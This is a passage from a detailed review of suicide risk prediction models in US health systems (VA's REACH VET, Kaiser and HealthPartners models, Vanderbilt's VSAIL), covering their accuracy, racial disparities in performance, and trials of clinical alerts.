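Harris and colleagues examined another group that the model has no variable for, veterans in contact with the criminal courts, jails or prisons. These veterans were 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of those flagged, so the model flagged many of them through other variables. Its PPV for attempts or deaths was slightly higher for them, at 6.8%. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, re-estimated the model's weights on data from 2021, with attempts and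 deaths together as the outcome, and the PPV for these veterans was 11.7%. Fitting a separate model to this group alone raised it to 12.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they then added four predictors that clinicians had suggested, including family discord and a positive C-SSRS screen, the PPV fell to 12.1%. They tested each model on the same data they had used to fit it, so these figures are optimistic. But the results give some reason to doubt that adding variables specific to a group will improve accuracy much.

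### REACH VET 2.0

VA replaced the original model in June 2025. According to a Military.com article, *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, the new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence as inputs and no longer uses race or ethnicity. By then the programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans.

A 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health* describes the new model. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers combined several models into one, using records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, including features of the area where a patient lives. The summary reports "improved case identification, greater risk concentration and equitable performance across demographic groups". It gives no sensitivity, no PPV and no results for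 women or for any racial group, so readers cannot tell from it whether the new model finds 3% of suicides or 10%, or what the developers counted as equitable.

Going from 61 predictors to 650 reverses the earlier decision to simplify. Modern methods work better with many variables, and VA has an unusual amount of data. If suicides continued at their 2018 rate, four years of records would contain about 8,600 deaths, or 13 for each predictor, just above the usual minimum of ten. VA staff were acting on flags for most of those four years. If their help prevented some suicides, the new model will underestimate the risk that similar patients face without help.

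The original model used race and still gave Black patients scores that were high for their recorded suicide rate. If being white added to a patient's score, removing race would by itself raise Black patients' scores relative to white patients' and widen the gap between Black patients' scores and their recorded rate, which may not be what critics expect. The new predictors could offset this. If they don't, more Black veterans might receive a call, which would be welcome if official records miss some of their suicides.

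Dent and colleagues' data on deaths end in 2021, four years before VA switched models, so the published results on attempts and deaths all concern the old model.

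## Models from large US health plans and their unequal accuracy by race

In 2018 the Mental Health Research Network, a group of researchers who work inside US health systems, published suicide prediction models based on civilians' records. Women made about two thirds of the visits in those records, whereas VA's model was trained mostly on male veterans' records. The network's patients are also numerous and varied enough for researchers to compare accuracy by race directly.

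### A score for every visit

Seven health systems supplied the records: HealthPartners in Minnesota, Henry Ford Health in Michigan, and the Colorado, Hawaii, Northwest, Southern California and Washington regions of Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats its members. According to the review *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, the 2018 study covered nearly 20 million visits by 2.96 million patients aged 13 or over. Within 90 days of a visit, there were 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicide deaths.

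The models score each visit, whereas VA scores each patient once a month. Each time someone sees a mental health specialist, or a general doctor who records a mental health diagnosis, the model estimates their suicide risk over the next 90 days. The same patient can therefore get a high score in March and a low one in June. Sensitivity is also calculated by visit, as the share flagged among visits followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, so someone who saw a therapist eight times in the 90 days before an attempt counts eight times.

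Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors*, describe how the models work. The developers began with 313 possible predictors, each a yes-or-no fact from up to five years of records. These cover age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance, diagnoses, psychiatric prescriptions, past attempts, and psychiatric emergency visits and hospital stays. They also include answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form whose last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Penalised regression, the method that shortened VA's list, then dropped the predictors that added little. The developers fitted four models to about 65% of the visits and tested them on the rest. These are the results when the threshold is the top 1% of scores:

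| Outcome within 90 days | Type of visit | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | Mental health specialist | 0.851 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Suicide attempt | General medical | 0.853 | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| Suicide death | Mental health specialist | 0.861 | 23.1% | 0.62% |
| Suicide death | General medical | 0.833 | 20.9% | 0.31% |

The AUCs are nearly the same for attempts and deaths, but the PPVs differ by a factor of almost 20 because deaths are much rarer.

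More elaborate methods barely improve on this. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, gave neural networks and other methods some 1,500 predictors, including the timing and frequency of past events. For attempts after specialist visits, the best combination had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.848 for the original model on the same data. They also found that the original model overestimated risk for the 1% of specialist visits with the highest scores, predicting that 14.9% would be followed by an attempt when 10.4% were.

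The attempt model also performed fairly well in a region that had not supplied data for it. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts After Implementation* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.82 across 1.4 million mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. With the threshold at the top 5%, sensitivity was 41.3% and PPV 6.4%. Clinicians across the region would have received a median of 162 alerts each weekday at that threshold, and 14 at the top 1%.

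### Patients with a familiar history

Cruz and colleagues also asked whether the models identify people a clinician would not have considered at risk. In a set of 27 million visits, they counted how many high-scoring ones involved a patient with a recorded history of self-harm, a psychiatric emergency visit or a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Such patients accounted for 99% of specialist visits in the top 2% of scores for a suicide attempt, and 66% of those between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

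The overlap was smaller for suicide deaths and in general medicine. Of the general medical visits in the top 2% of scores for suicide death, 21% involved a patient with none of those three risk factors in the past year. So the models sometimes flag patients without an obvious history, though seldom in specialist care.

Cruz and colleagues find this reassuring, since some clinicians had feared that a flag would shock patients with no history of suicidal behaviour. A psychiatric emergency visit in the past year is common among these patients, so a rule that flagged everyone with any of the three risk factors would flag more than a fifth of specialist visits. The models are still useful because they rank those patients by risk. But they rely on recorded history, and there is less of it for patients who could not get care or whose clinician missed the diagnosis.

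### The scores in use

Care managers at HealthPartners' insurance plan began using the scores in July 2019 (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2019), 14 months after the network announced its models.

Kaiser Permanente Washington tried a suicide risk model in a mental health clinic. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) describes how the clinic's schedule flagged any patient with at least a 3% predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. Clinicians were to ask flagged patients the C-SSRS questions even if they had not reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Between December 2019 and March 2020, the model flagged 161 of 4,789 visits.

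| What the patient reported on the PHQ-9 | Flagged visits | C-SSRS completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent suicidal thoughts | 57 | 54 |
| Infrequent or no suicidal thoughts | 75 | 10 |
| No answer | 29 | 1 |

Clinicians already had to use the C-SSRS with the first group. The flag was the only prompt at the other 104 visits, and clinicians used the C-SSRS at 11 of them. Richards and colleagues concluded that the flag was cheap and simple but did not work. Clinicians told the researchers that they doubted the flag's accuracy and worried about liability if they knew a patient was at risk but could not get them further care. Some patients feared that a flag would lead to coercive treatment.

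The Northern California team prepared its clinicians more thoroughly. Hsin, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care*, adapted the model for a patient's first mental health appointment, because over 70% of the patients who drop out of treatment do so after the first or second visit. A manager sees the flag and alerts the clinician, who prioritizes a suicide risk assessment at the appointment. If the patient doesn't turn up, staff try twice more to reach them. The team interviewed patients and managers beforehand, wrote sample scripts for conversations where the score and the patient's answers disagree, and reviewed individual cases before moving the threshold. One patient hoped the model would help clinicians "not miss the silent kids". The findings of Cruz and colleagues suggest that it is more likely to help with patients who deny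 suicidal thoughts but have a worrying record than with those who have no record.

From October 2023 to April 2024, the model scored 56,124 first appointments. Hsin and colleagues leave the study of the model's effects on care and suicide to future work.

A randomised trial should give better evidence. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation*, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) planned to introduce the model in random order at more than 50 behavioural health clinics in three of the network's systems, and to compare suicide attempts before and after each clinic started. They expected about 395,000 patients, with enrolment ending in July 2025. The design suits the question, but its power is limited. They calculated that the trial could detect an absolute difference of 1.5 percentage points in attempts. That figure makes sense only for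 flagged patients, because only 0.6% of all visits precede an attempt. If about 6% of flagged patients would otherwise make an attempt, as in Northern California, flagging would have to prevent roughly a quarter of those attempts for the trial to detect a benefit reliably.

### Accuracy by race

In 2021 Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute and four colleagues tested whether models of this kind work equally well for different racial groups. They used 13,980,570 mental health visits by 1.4 million patients at the seven systems between 2009 and 2017. There were 768 suicide deaths, which followed 3,143 of the visits by 90 days or less. The team fitted two new models to the visits of half the patients and tested them on the other half. One was a penalised logistic regression and the other a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn that a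 predictor matters more in one group than in another. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the AUCs for every group:

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide | Per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
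| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

Coley told Psychiatric News that the team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across groups, and it was not.

The gaps in sensitivity are much wider. With the threshold at the top 10% of scores, the logistic regression flagged 62.2% of the White patients' visits that preceded a suicide, 27.5% of those by patients with no recorded race, and 10.0% of those by Black patients. For the random forest, the figures were 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that with the threshold at the top 5%, one of the models identified nearly half of White patients' suicides but only about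 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

These percentages rest on very few people. The 65 visits by Black patients come from the whole dataset, and only about half of them were in the test set. Three and two visits out of 30 would give the figures of 10.0% and 6.7%. The visits are also not independent, since there were about four for every death. If that ratio held in each group, the 65 visits came from about 16 Black patients and the 21 visits from about five American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

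So the exact numbers are unreliable, and a single visit could account for the difference between 10.0% and 6.7%. The gap between Black and White patients is harder to dismiss. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity at the top 10% runs from 0% to 23% for Black patients, while the interval for White patients starts at 59%. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval for the logistic regression's AUC runs from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.69. Other studies have even less data. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests of other models, but one set of test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity could only have been 0% or 100%.

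The logistic regression could have a moderately good AUC for Black patients (0.775) and a sensitivity of only 10% because the AUC compares Black patients only with one another, while sensitivity depends on how many of them score above a threshold that is the same for everybody. Recorded suicides followed Black patients' visits about a fifth as often as White patients' visits, so a model fitted to those records will give Black patients lower scores, and few will reach the top 10%. If the records are right, even an accurate model would produce some of the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients. Low recorded rates can't explain the results for American Indian and Alaska Native patients or for those with no recorded race. Their recorded suicide rates were close to or above the White rate, yet the models ranked them badly.

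### Models that predict attempts

Coley's team built its models for the study to predict suicide deaths, whereas the models Kaiser Permanente uses in its clinics predict suicide attempts. The institute says an audit of the Washington model found no racial disparity in its performance. Hsin and colleagues also found similar accuracy across racial and ethnic groups in Northern California, and Shortreed and colleagues report that their comparison of simple and complex models had the same result in every group.

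Recorded suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths and more evenly spread across racial groups. In Shortreed and colleagues' test data, an attempt followed 0.52% of Black patients' specialist visits and 0.71% of White patients'. A model that predicts attempts therefore has far more cases to learn from in each group, and the data give less basis for scoring one group much lower than another.

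An audit can still miss a problem because it counts only recorded attempts. If Black patients get less care, their records will be missing both predictors and outcomes, and the model can look accurate on the attempts that remain. The Washington clinic's figures give a small reason for concern. Black patients made 286 of the 4,789 visits, and the model flagged one of those 286. At the average rate it would have flagged about ten, or seven or eight after adjusting for Black patients' lower rate of recorded attempts. The difference could be chance, since the 286 visits may have come from only a hundred or so people, but a health system should keep monitoring figures like these after an audit.

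### Possible causes

Coley's team suggested several reasons for the gaps. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist who worked on both the 2018 models and the 2021 study, told Psychiatric News that "we cannot say exactly which reason is responsible".

Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face more barriers to mental health care, and when they do get care, clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat their conditions. Their records therefore contain fewer of the facts that raise a risk score. The results for patients with no recorded race support this explanation for the models' lower accuracy. The models performed badly for that group, which had 313 visits followed by suicide, enough for a reasonably firm estimate. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked whether these patients distrust the health system or have too few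 appointments for anyone to have noted their race. In both cases, the rest of their record probably contains little information too.

Misclassified deaths may also contribute, since officials more often leave the intent undetermined when a Black person dies. But the network's original models already count deaths of undetermined intent as suicides. If Coley's team used the same definition, their data would miss only suicides that officials recorded as accidents or something else. Better classification might recover some of these. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of death investigations in 37 US states in which models identified suicides among Black people significantly better when trained on narratives specific to that group.

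Coley also points out that developers fit models for accuracy over all patients, which favours the largest group, here White patients. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also worked well for Asian patients, who made about half as many visits as Black patients but nearly three times as many visits that were followed by suicide. This suggests that the number of deaths matters more than the number of visits. The network would need more than 30 times as much data to have as many visits followed by suicide for Black patients as for White patients.

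Suicide risk may also follow different patterns in different groups. For instance, suicide is more concentrated among the young in American Indian and Alaska Native populations.

### Two existing models in an Apache community

*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) draws on many more cases than Coley's study. With the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe, the researchers tested existing models on five years of records from one unit of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to tribal communities. The data covered about 332,000 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. In the wider set of records, 324 patients had attempted suicide and 37 had died by suicide.

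The network's primary care model had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days, compared with 0.68 for a model from Vanderbilt University and 0.66 for the unit's existing screening. For deaths, the network's model had an AUC of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.92), while screening had identified none of the people who died.

Both models were badly calibrated at first. The researchers corrected this by adjusting each model's scores to match the risks they observed locally. This adjustment needs local data but leaves the ranking of patients by risk essentially unchanged.

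Comparing AUCs makes the model look a little better against screening than it is, because a tool that ranks patients across all levels of risk tends to get a higher AUC than one that gives only a yes or no. Haroz and colleagues counted a visit as identified by screening if the patient had recently screened positive, had a recent diagnosis of suicidal thoughts, or had ever had a recorded attempt. This rule had a sensitivity of about 37%. At the same sensitivity, staff using the network's model would have had to evaluate 50 visits for every true case, compared with 39 for screening. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither was clearly better at that point. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to identify more true cases, though at 70% sensitivity they would have to evaluate 123 visits for each one.

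These results are far better than the AUC of 0.599 that Coley's team found for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. For attempts, at least, Haroz and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it rests on hundreds of patients. The setting probably helped the model. People on the reservation have few other places to go for care, so one set of records shows most of what happens to them. Risk patterns did differ, as only five of the model's ten most important predictors were still in the top ten in this community. The model still ranked patients well, which suggests that such models fail elsewhere more because of missing records than because of different risk patterns. However, tribes differ, so these findings from one community may not hold in others.

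### Remedies and their costs

The easiest change is to drop race as an input, as VA did in 2025. As with VA's model, this would probably raise Black patients' scores and produce more false alarms, measured against recorded suicides. It would do little to help the model rank patients within a group it ranks badly. In a logistic regression, a single term for race adds the same amount to the score of everyone in the group, so removing it doesn't by itself change their order. Health systems still need to record race to check the results.

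A health system could set a separate cutoff for each racial group so that the model flags the same share of visits followed by suicide in every group. But lowering a group's cutoff also flags more of its low-risk patients. A rough calculation from the study's AUCs and suicide rates estimates how many. It assumes that scores follow bell-shaped curves of equal width and sets each cutoff to flag half of the visits followed by suicide.

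| Patients | Share of visits flagged | Flags per visit followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 700 |
| Black | 14% | 5,100 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 36% | 3,300 |

For Black patients, most of the extra false alarms come from the low recorded suicide rate, and the true number of false alarms would be lower if records miss some suicides. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the extra false alarms come from poor ranking of patients by risk, and staff would have to follow up more than a third of all visits. Two patients with the same score would also receive different care because of their race. This may be acceptable if a flag leads to a few more questions, but much less so if it can lead to compulsory treatment.

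Local retraining means refitting a model to the patients it will assess. The Apache community's unit now has such a model, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the network's model. That is a small gain for the work involved, since retraining requires years of records, enough suicide attempts to learn from, and people who can maintain the model. Recalibrating an existing model takes less work and may achieve most of the benefit. Retraining is also least feasible where the problem is worst, because a health system with few Black patients may see only one or two suicides among them in a year.

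*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) tested how the local model could be used in the unit's emergency department. Staff there ask every adult the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a short set of questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The study covered 26,896 visits with a recorded answer between 2019 and 2021, 102 of which were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days.

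| Who counts as at risk | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on the ASQ | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Model's top 5% | 42.9% | 3.5% |
| Model's top 25% | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| ASQ or model's top 5% | 47.8% | 2.7% |
| ASQ or model's top 25% | 79.5% | 1.2% |
| Both ASQ and model's top 5% | 12.9% | 5.0% |

Screening performed poorly. Of the 55 people who attempted or died by suicide, 41, including everyone who died, had not screened positive at any emergency visit in the previous 90 days. No one has validated the ASQ in American Indian communities, and Goklish and colleagues suggest that how staff ask the questions, or patients' trust in the health system, may affect the answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the model, because its inputs include earlier screening results.

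Requiring both a positive screen and a high score gives the best PPV but misses seven in eight cases. Goklish and colleagues also consider it unworkable, since staff could hardly ignore a patient's disclosure of suicidal thoughts just because the model's score was low. They favour keeping universal screening and using the model to flag at-risk patients who screen negative or are never screened. Staff did not screen the patient at 37% of emergency visits.

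How many visits to flag depends on staffing. Adding the model's top 5% to the ASQ would flag about 1,000 more visits over the two years and catch about 31 more of the 102, or one for every 32 extra flags. Adding the top 25% instead would flag about 6,200 more visits and catch 63 more, or one for every 98. In a community with a high suicide rate, a brief conversation could well be worthwhile at either ratio if it helps. The Native-RISE trial is testing the local model together with brief follow-up contacts at three Indian Health Service clinics that serve the White Mountain Apache Tribe and the Navajo Nation. MedPath's *Native-RISE (Risk Identification for Suicide and Enhanced Care)* lists the trial as enrolling patients by invitation.

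## Vanderbilt's alerts and what clinicians did with them

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an academic medical centre in Tennessee, wanted a suicide risk model for departments where staff often don't ask patients about suicide. Staff in mental health clinics usually ask without a prompt. The Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL) estimates the chance that a patient will attempt suicide in the next 30 days. In 2022 Vanderbilt began a randomised trial of alerts based on these estimates, the first such trial for a suicide risk model as far as the researchers knew. The main outcome was how often clinicians who received an alert decided to act on it.

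### A silent test on live records

VSAIL is a random forest trained on records from before 2017, covering 3,250 cases of attempted suicide that reviewers had confirmed by hand and 12,695 adults with no recorded attempt. Its inputs are age, sex, race, diagnoses, prescriptions, number of past hospital visits, and how deprived the patient's zip code is. Because the model needs no questionnaire, it can score a patient in any department at check-in.

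Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran VSAIL from June 2019 to April 2020 without showing anyone the scores. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients on the wards, in the emergency department and in day surgery. Within 30 days of discharge, the records showed 129 suicide attempts by 85 people, and 946 visits for suicidal thoughts by 395 people. The AUCs were:

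| Setting | Suicidal thoughts | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| General hospital | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Emergency department | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Inpatient psychiatry | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The study's abstract gives AUCs of 0.84 for the whole centre and 0.63 for psychiatry but doesn't say that both are for suicidal thoughts. For attempts, which VSAIL was trained to predict, the figures are 0.80 and 0.54, so in psychiatry the model was barely better than guessing. Many psychiatric inpatients share the diagnoses and prescriptions that would make a patient stand out elsewhere, and their treatment is meant to prevent attempts. For suicidal thoughts, the AUC for the whole centre is also higher than in any single setting, probably in part because the model scores psychiatric patients above surgical ones, which clinicians could do themselves.

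The more recent *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* supports the same conclusion. Among emergency patients who already had suicidal thoughts, VSAIL had an AUC of 0.65 at one site and 0.55 at another. Models using psychosocial factors from clinicians' notes reached 0.73 and 0.69, and adding VSAIL to them made almost no difference.

Among the visits with the highest scores in the 2021 validation, one in 271 preceded an attempt and one in 23 preceded a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts. For attempts, the number needed to screen was 256 for men and 323 for women. It was 373 for White patients, 176 for Black patients and 407 for everyone else. Walsh and colleagues concluded that performance held up across demographic groups. Like the PPV, the number needed to screen improves where attempts are more common, and recorded attempts were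 about a third more common among Black patients than among White ones, so the lower number for Black patients doesn't necessarily mean the model worked better for them. It also doesn't measure missed cases, which were the main problem with the health plans' models. Only 18 Black patients had a recorded attempt, too few for a firm conclusion.

The scores were miscalibrated at first, as the team had expected. One in five people in the training data had attempted suicide, but an attempt followed only about one in 900 live predictions. The researchers recalibrated the model on the first five months of results and applied the correction to the next five. A standard test detected miscalibration before the correction (p = 0.001) but not after (p = 0.26).

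In departments that did not screen everyone, the predicted risks were several times too high. There, 6,517 visits had a predicted risk of at least 2%, the level Vanderbilt later chose for its alerts, and an attempt followed 29 of them, or 0.45%. The ranking was still useful, because those visits were a tenth of the total and accounted for half of the 58 attempts. In departments that already screened everyone, the tenth of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for only seven of 45 attempts.

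Walsh and colleagues also suggest using the model to decide whom not to screen. They estimate that skipping patients with scores near zero would save clinicians 50 hours a month, assuming a minute per patient. But more than three quarters of these patients' visits were in departments that did not screen everyone anyway, so the saving would be closer to 12 hours.

### Adding the C-SSRS

Since 2018 Vanderbilt's nurses have asked emergency patients the C-SSRS questions as a matter of routine. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, compared the answers with VSAIL's scores at 120,398 visits and tested several ways of combining the two. These are the results for suicide attempts within 30 days:

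| Method | AUC | Sensitivity, top 10% | PPV, top 10% | Sensitivity, top 5% | PPV, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSAIL | 0.73 | 28.8% | 0.4% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| C-SSRS answers | 0.82 | 76.6% | 0.5% | 73.2% | 2.5% |
| Combined | 0.87–0.89 | 78–80% | 1.3–1.4% | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% |

Combining the C-SSRS with VSAIL gave a higher AUC than either method alone. One of the simplest combinations scored highest. It used the C-SSRS for anyone who disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and VSAIL for everyone else.

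But the benefit depends on the threshold. Patients disclosed something at about 4% or 5% of visits, so a list of the top 5% consists almost entirely of people who disclosed, and VSAIL adds little. A list of the top 10% has to include some people who answered no to everything. The C-SSRS gives all of them the same score, and because of these ties its "top 10%" covered about 24% of visits. VSAIL can rank those patients, which is why the combination had more than twice the PPV of the C-SSRS alone at that threshold. A hospital that can follow up only the few patients at highest risk would gain almost nothing by adding the model to universal screening.

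The two methods also identified different people. Of 514 suicide attempts within 180 days, 237 were in the top tenth for risk only on the C-SSRS and 73 only on VSAIL. The people whom only VSAIL identified were more often men and had longer medical records. A quarter of them, only 18 people, had no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, compared with 7% of those whom only the C-SSRS identified. The health plans' models seldom identified such patients in specialist care.

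Help for patients who screened positive may have made screening look slightly less accurate than it was. Wilimitis and colleagues also found that VSAIL worked better for White patients than for others. On a measure that roughly averages PPV across all levels of sensitivity, it scored 0.107 for White patients and 0.024 for other patients. Both numbers are unexpectedly higher than the 0.014 for all patients together, so the size of the gap is doubtful. The finding is still a reason not to rely on the favourable figure for Black patients in the earlier validation.

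### The pop-up and the icon

The trial took place in three groups of neurology clinics, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive problems. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a raised risk of suicide, but not all the clinics had a routine for screening. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*.

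Adults who came for ordinary care between August 2022 and February 2023 were eligible if VSAIL estimated their risk at 2% or more, unless staff elsewhere at Vanderbilt had asked them the C-SSRS questions within the past week. These criteria selected 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), by 561 patients. The records software then randomly assigned each visit to one of two kinds of alert, so the same clinician could receive both.

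At 289 visits, a window popped up when the clinician opened the patient's chart. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, the trial's registry entry, lists five possible responses: complete the C-SSRS, agree to screen in some other way, disagree and give a reason, state that someone had already screened the patient, or dismiss the window. At the other 307 visits, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel of the chart, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them.

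| | Pop-up | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The odds ratio, adjusted for clinicians who saw several flagged patients, was 17.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 48.8. Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but 17.7 is a ratio of odds, and the rate was about 11 times as high. Either way, the difference is very large for a change in how a computer displays the same information.

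The second row of results overstates what patients received. Clinicians recorded an assessment at only 52% of the visits where they answered the pop-up by choosing to screen. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have agreed because it was a quick way to close the window. The 22% is therefore the safer figure. In the same months of the previous year, before the alerts began, clinicians recorded an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores.

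So the icon did worse than no alert. Chance may explain part of that, but clinicians may also have come to rely on the pop-up and taken its absence as reassurance. If so, the trial slightly exaggerates the advantage of pop-ups, because clinicians who saw only icons would not expect a pop-up.

### What the alerts turned up

Clinicians did not choose to screen at 168 of the 289 pop-up visits, or 58%. These visits include disagreements, patients someone had already screened and windows that clinicians closed, so not all of them should be called dismissals. Walsh and colleagues do not give a separate count for each group in their results.

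Clinicians also gave no reason for the great majority of the alerts they did not follow. They left comments at 40 of the 596 visits. In 32 of these comments, they noted whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In four they said the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and in two they said they had put off screening.

In the 30 days after each visit, Vanderbilt's records showed no suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness in either group. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, since its average prediction of about 3.3% would mean roughly 20 attempts in 596 visits. The 0.45% rate from the validation would mean only two or three, so finding none is unsurprising.

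The absence of recorded suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) repeats the earlier finding that one in 23 flagged people later reported suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the trial would have had about 26 cases. It used a lower threshold than the one behind that figure, so fewer cases were likely, but not zero. The 2021 validation had covered hospital and emergency patients, not people attending outpatient clinics. Neurology outpatients with high scores may be at much lower risk than those patients, or their suicidal thoughts may seldom be recorded. They may also have sought help elsewhere, which Vanderbilt's records would miss.

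The trial could not show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. It compared two alerts and had no randomised group without an alert. Walsh and colleagues also state that it was too small to detect a change in attempts. If an attempt follows 0.45% of flagged visits, a trial would need nearly 80,000 flagged visits in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in attempts. These clinics had about 1,200 flagged visits a year. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had planned to extend the trial to other specialties for 18 months if the first phase met its goals, but the registry lists the study as complete with 596 participants, the number in the neurology phase alone.

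### A printed prompt in Minnesota

A smaller trial randomised 15 clinics to test a printed prompt (Rossom, Crain and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Pilot of a Clinical Decision Support Tool to Increase Suicide Screening*). HealthPartners, one of the systems that helped develop the health plans' models, used its primary care model to find patients in the top 5% of suicide risk who also had, or were at risk of, opioid addiction or overdose. In all 15 clinics, the staff who showed patients to their rooms printed a sheet about opioid risks for the clinician. In eight of them, the sheet also warned of raised suicide risk and recommended the C-SSRS.

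Within 14 days of a visit, clinicians had completed the C-SSRS with 14 of 69 patients (20.3%) in the clinics with the warning and 8 of 46 (17.4%) in the others. With only 115 patients, the confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide (0.41 to 3.65), so the warning might have more than tripled the odds of screening or more than halved them. But the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Vanderbilt's. Rossom and colleagues suggest trying pop-ups, or giving the task to nurses or social workers.

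Of the 22 patients who completed the C-SSRS, 16 had a first score of zero. The model may have been wrong about them, or they may have concealed suicidal thoughts. Rossom and colleagues note that patients who take prescribed opioids might fear losing them if they disclose such thoughts. They also cite earlier work in which 39% of patients who attempted suicide within 30 days had denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. When a flagged patient gives a negative answer, the clinician therefore has to decide whether to trust the flag or the answer, and neither trial tested how to do that.

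The HealthPartners trial was an offshoot of a larger trial on treating opioid addiction, which shows that prompts can change what clinicians do without improving patients' outcomes. I.M. Matters' *Clinical decision tool increased OUD treatment orders in primary care* (2025) reports that across 92 clinics the prompts led clinicians to order more treatment, but did not increase the number of days patients were covered by medication or change rates of overdose and death.

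### What clinicians say about the flags

Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators at HealthPartners and Kaiser Permanente's Washington and Northwest regions for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*. Most interviewees supported the idea of a risk model, and 60% had a favourable first impression. They complained mainly about what happened after the model flagged a patient.

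At HealthPartners, case managers received a weekly list of insurance plan members in the top 2.5% of risk, and the same names kept appearing. Many of these people already had all the support the case managers could offer. One case manager found it frustrating to make calls "that didn't really have a lot of purpose or meaning". Managers eventually let staff use their discretion when someone had recently completed an assessment, so some of the later overrides resulted from a sensible change of policy. Kline-Simon and colleagues likewise warn that the workload from alerts depends on how a health system handles repeats and on how many flagged patients its clinicians already know to be at risk.

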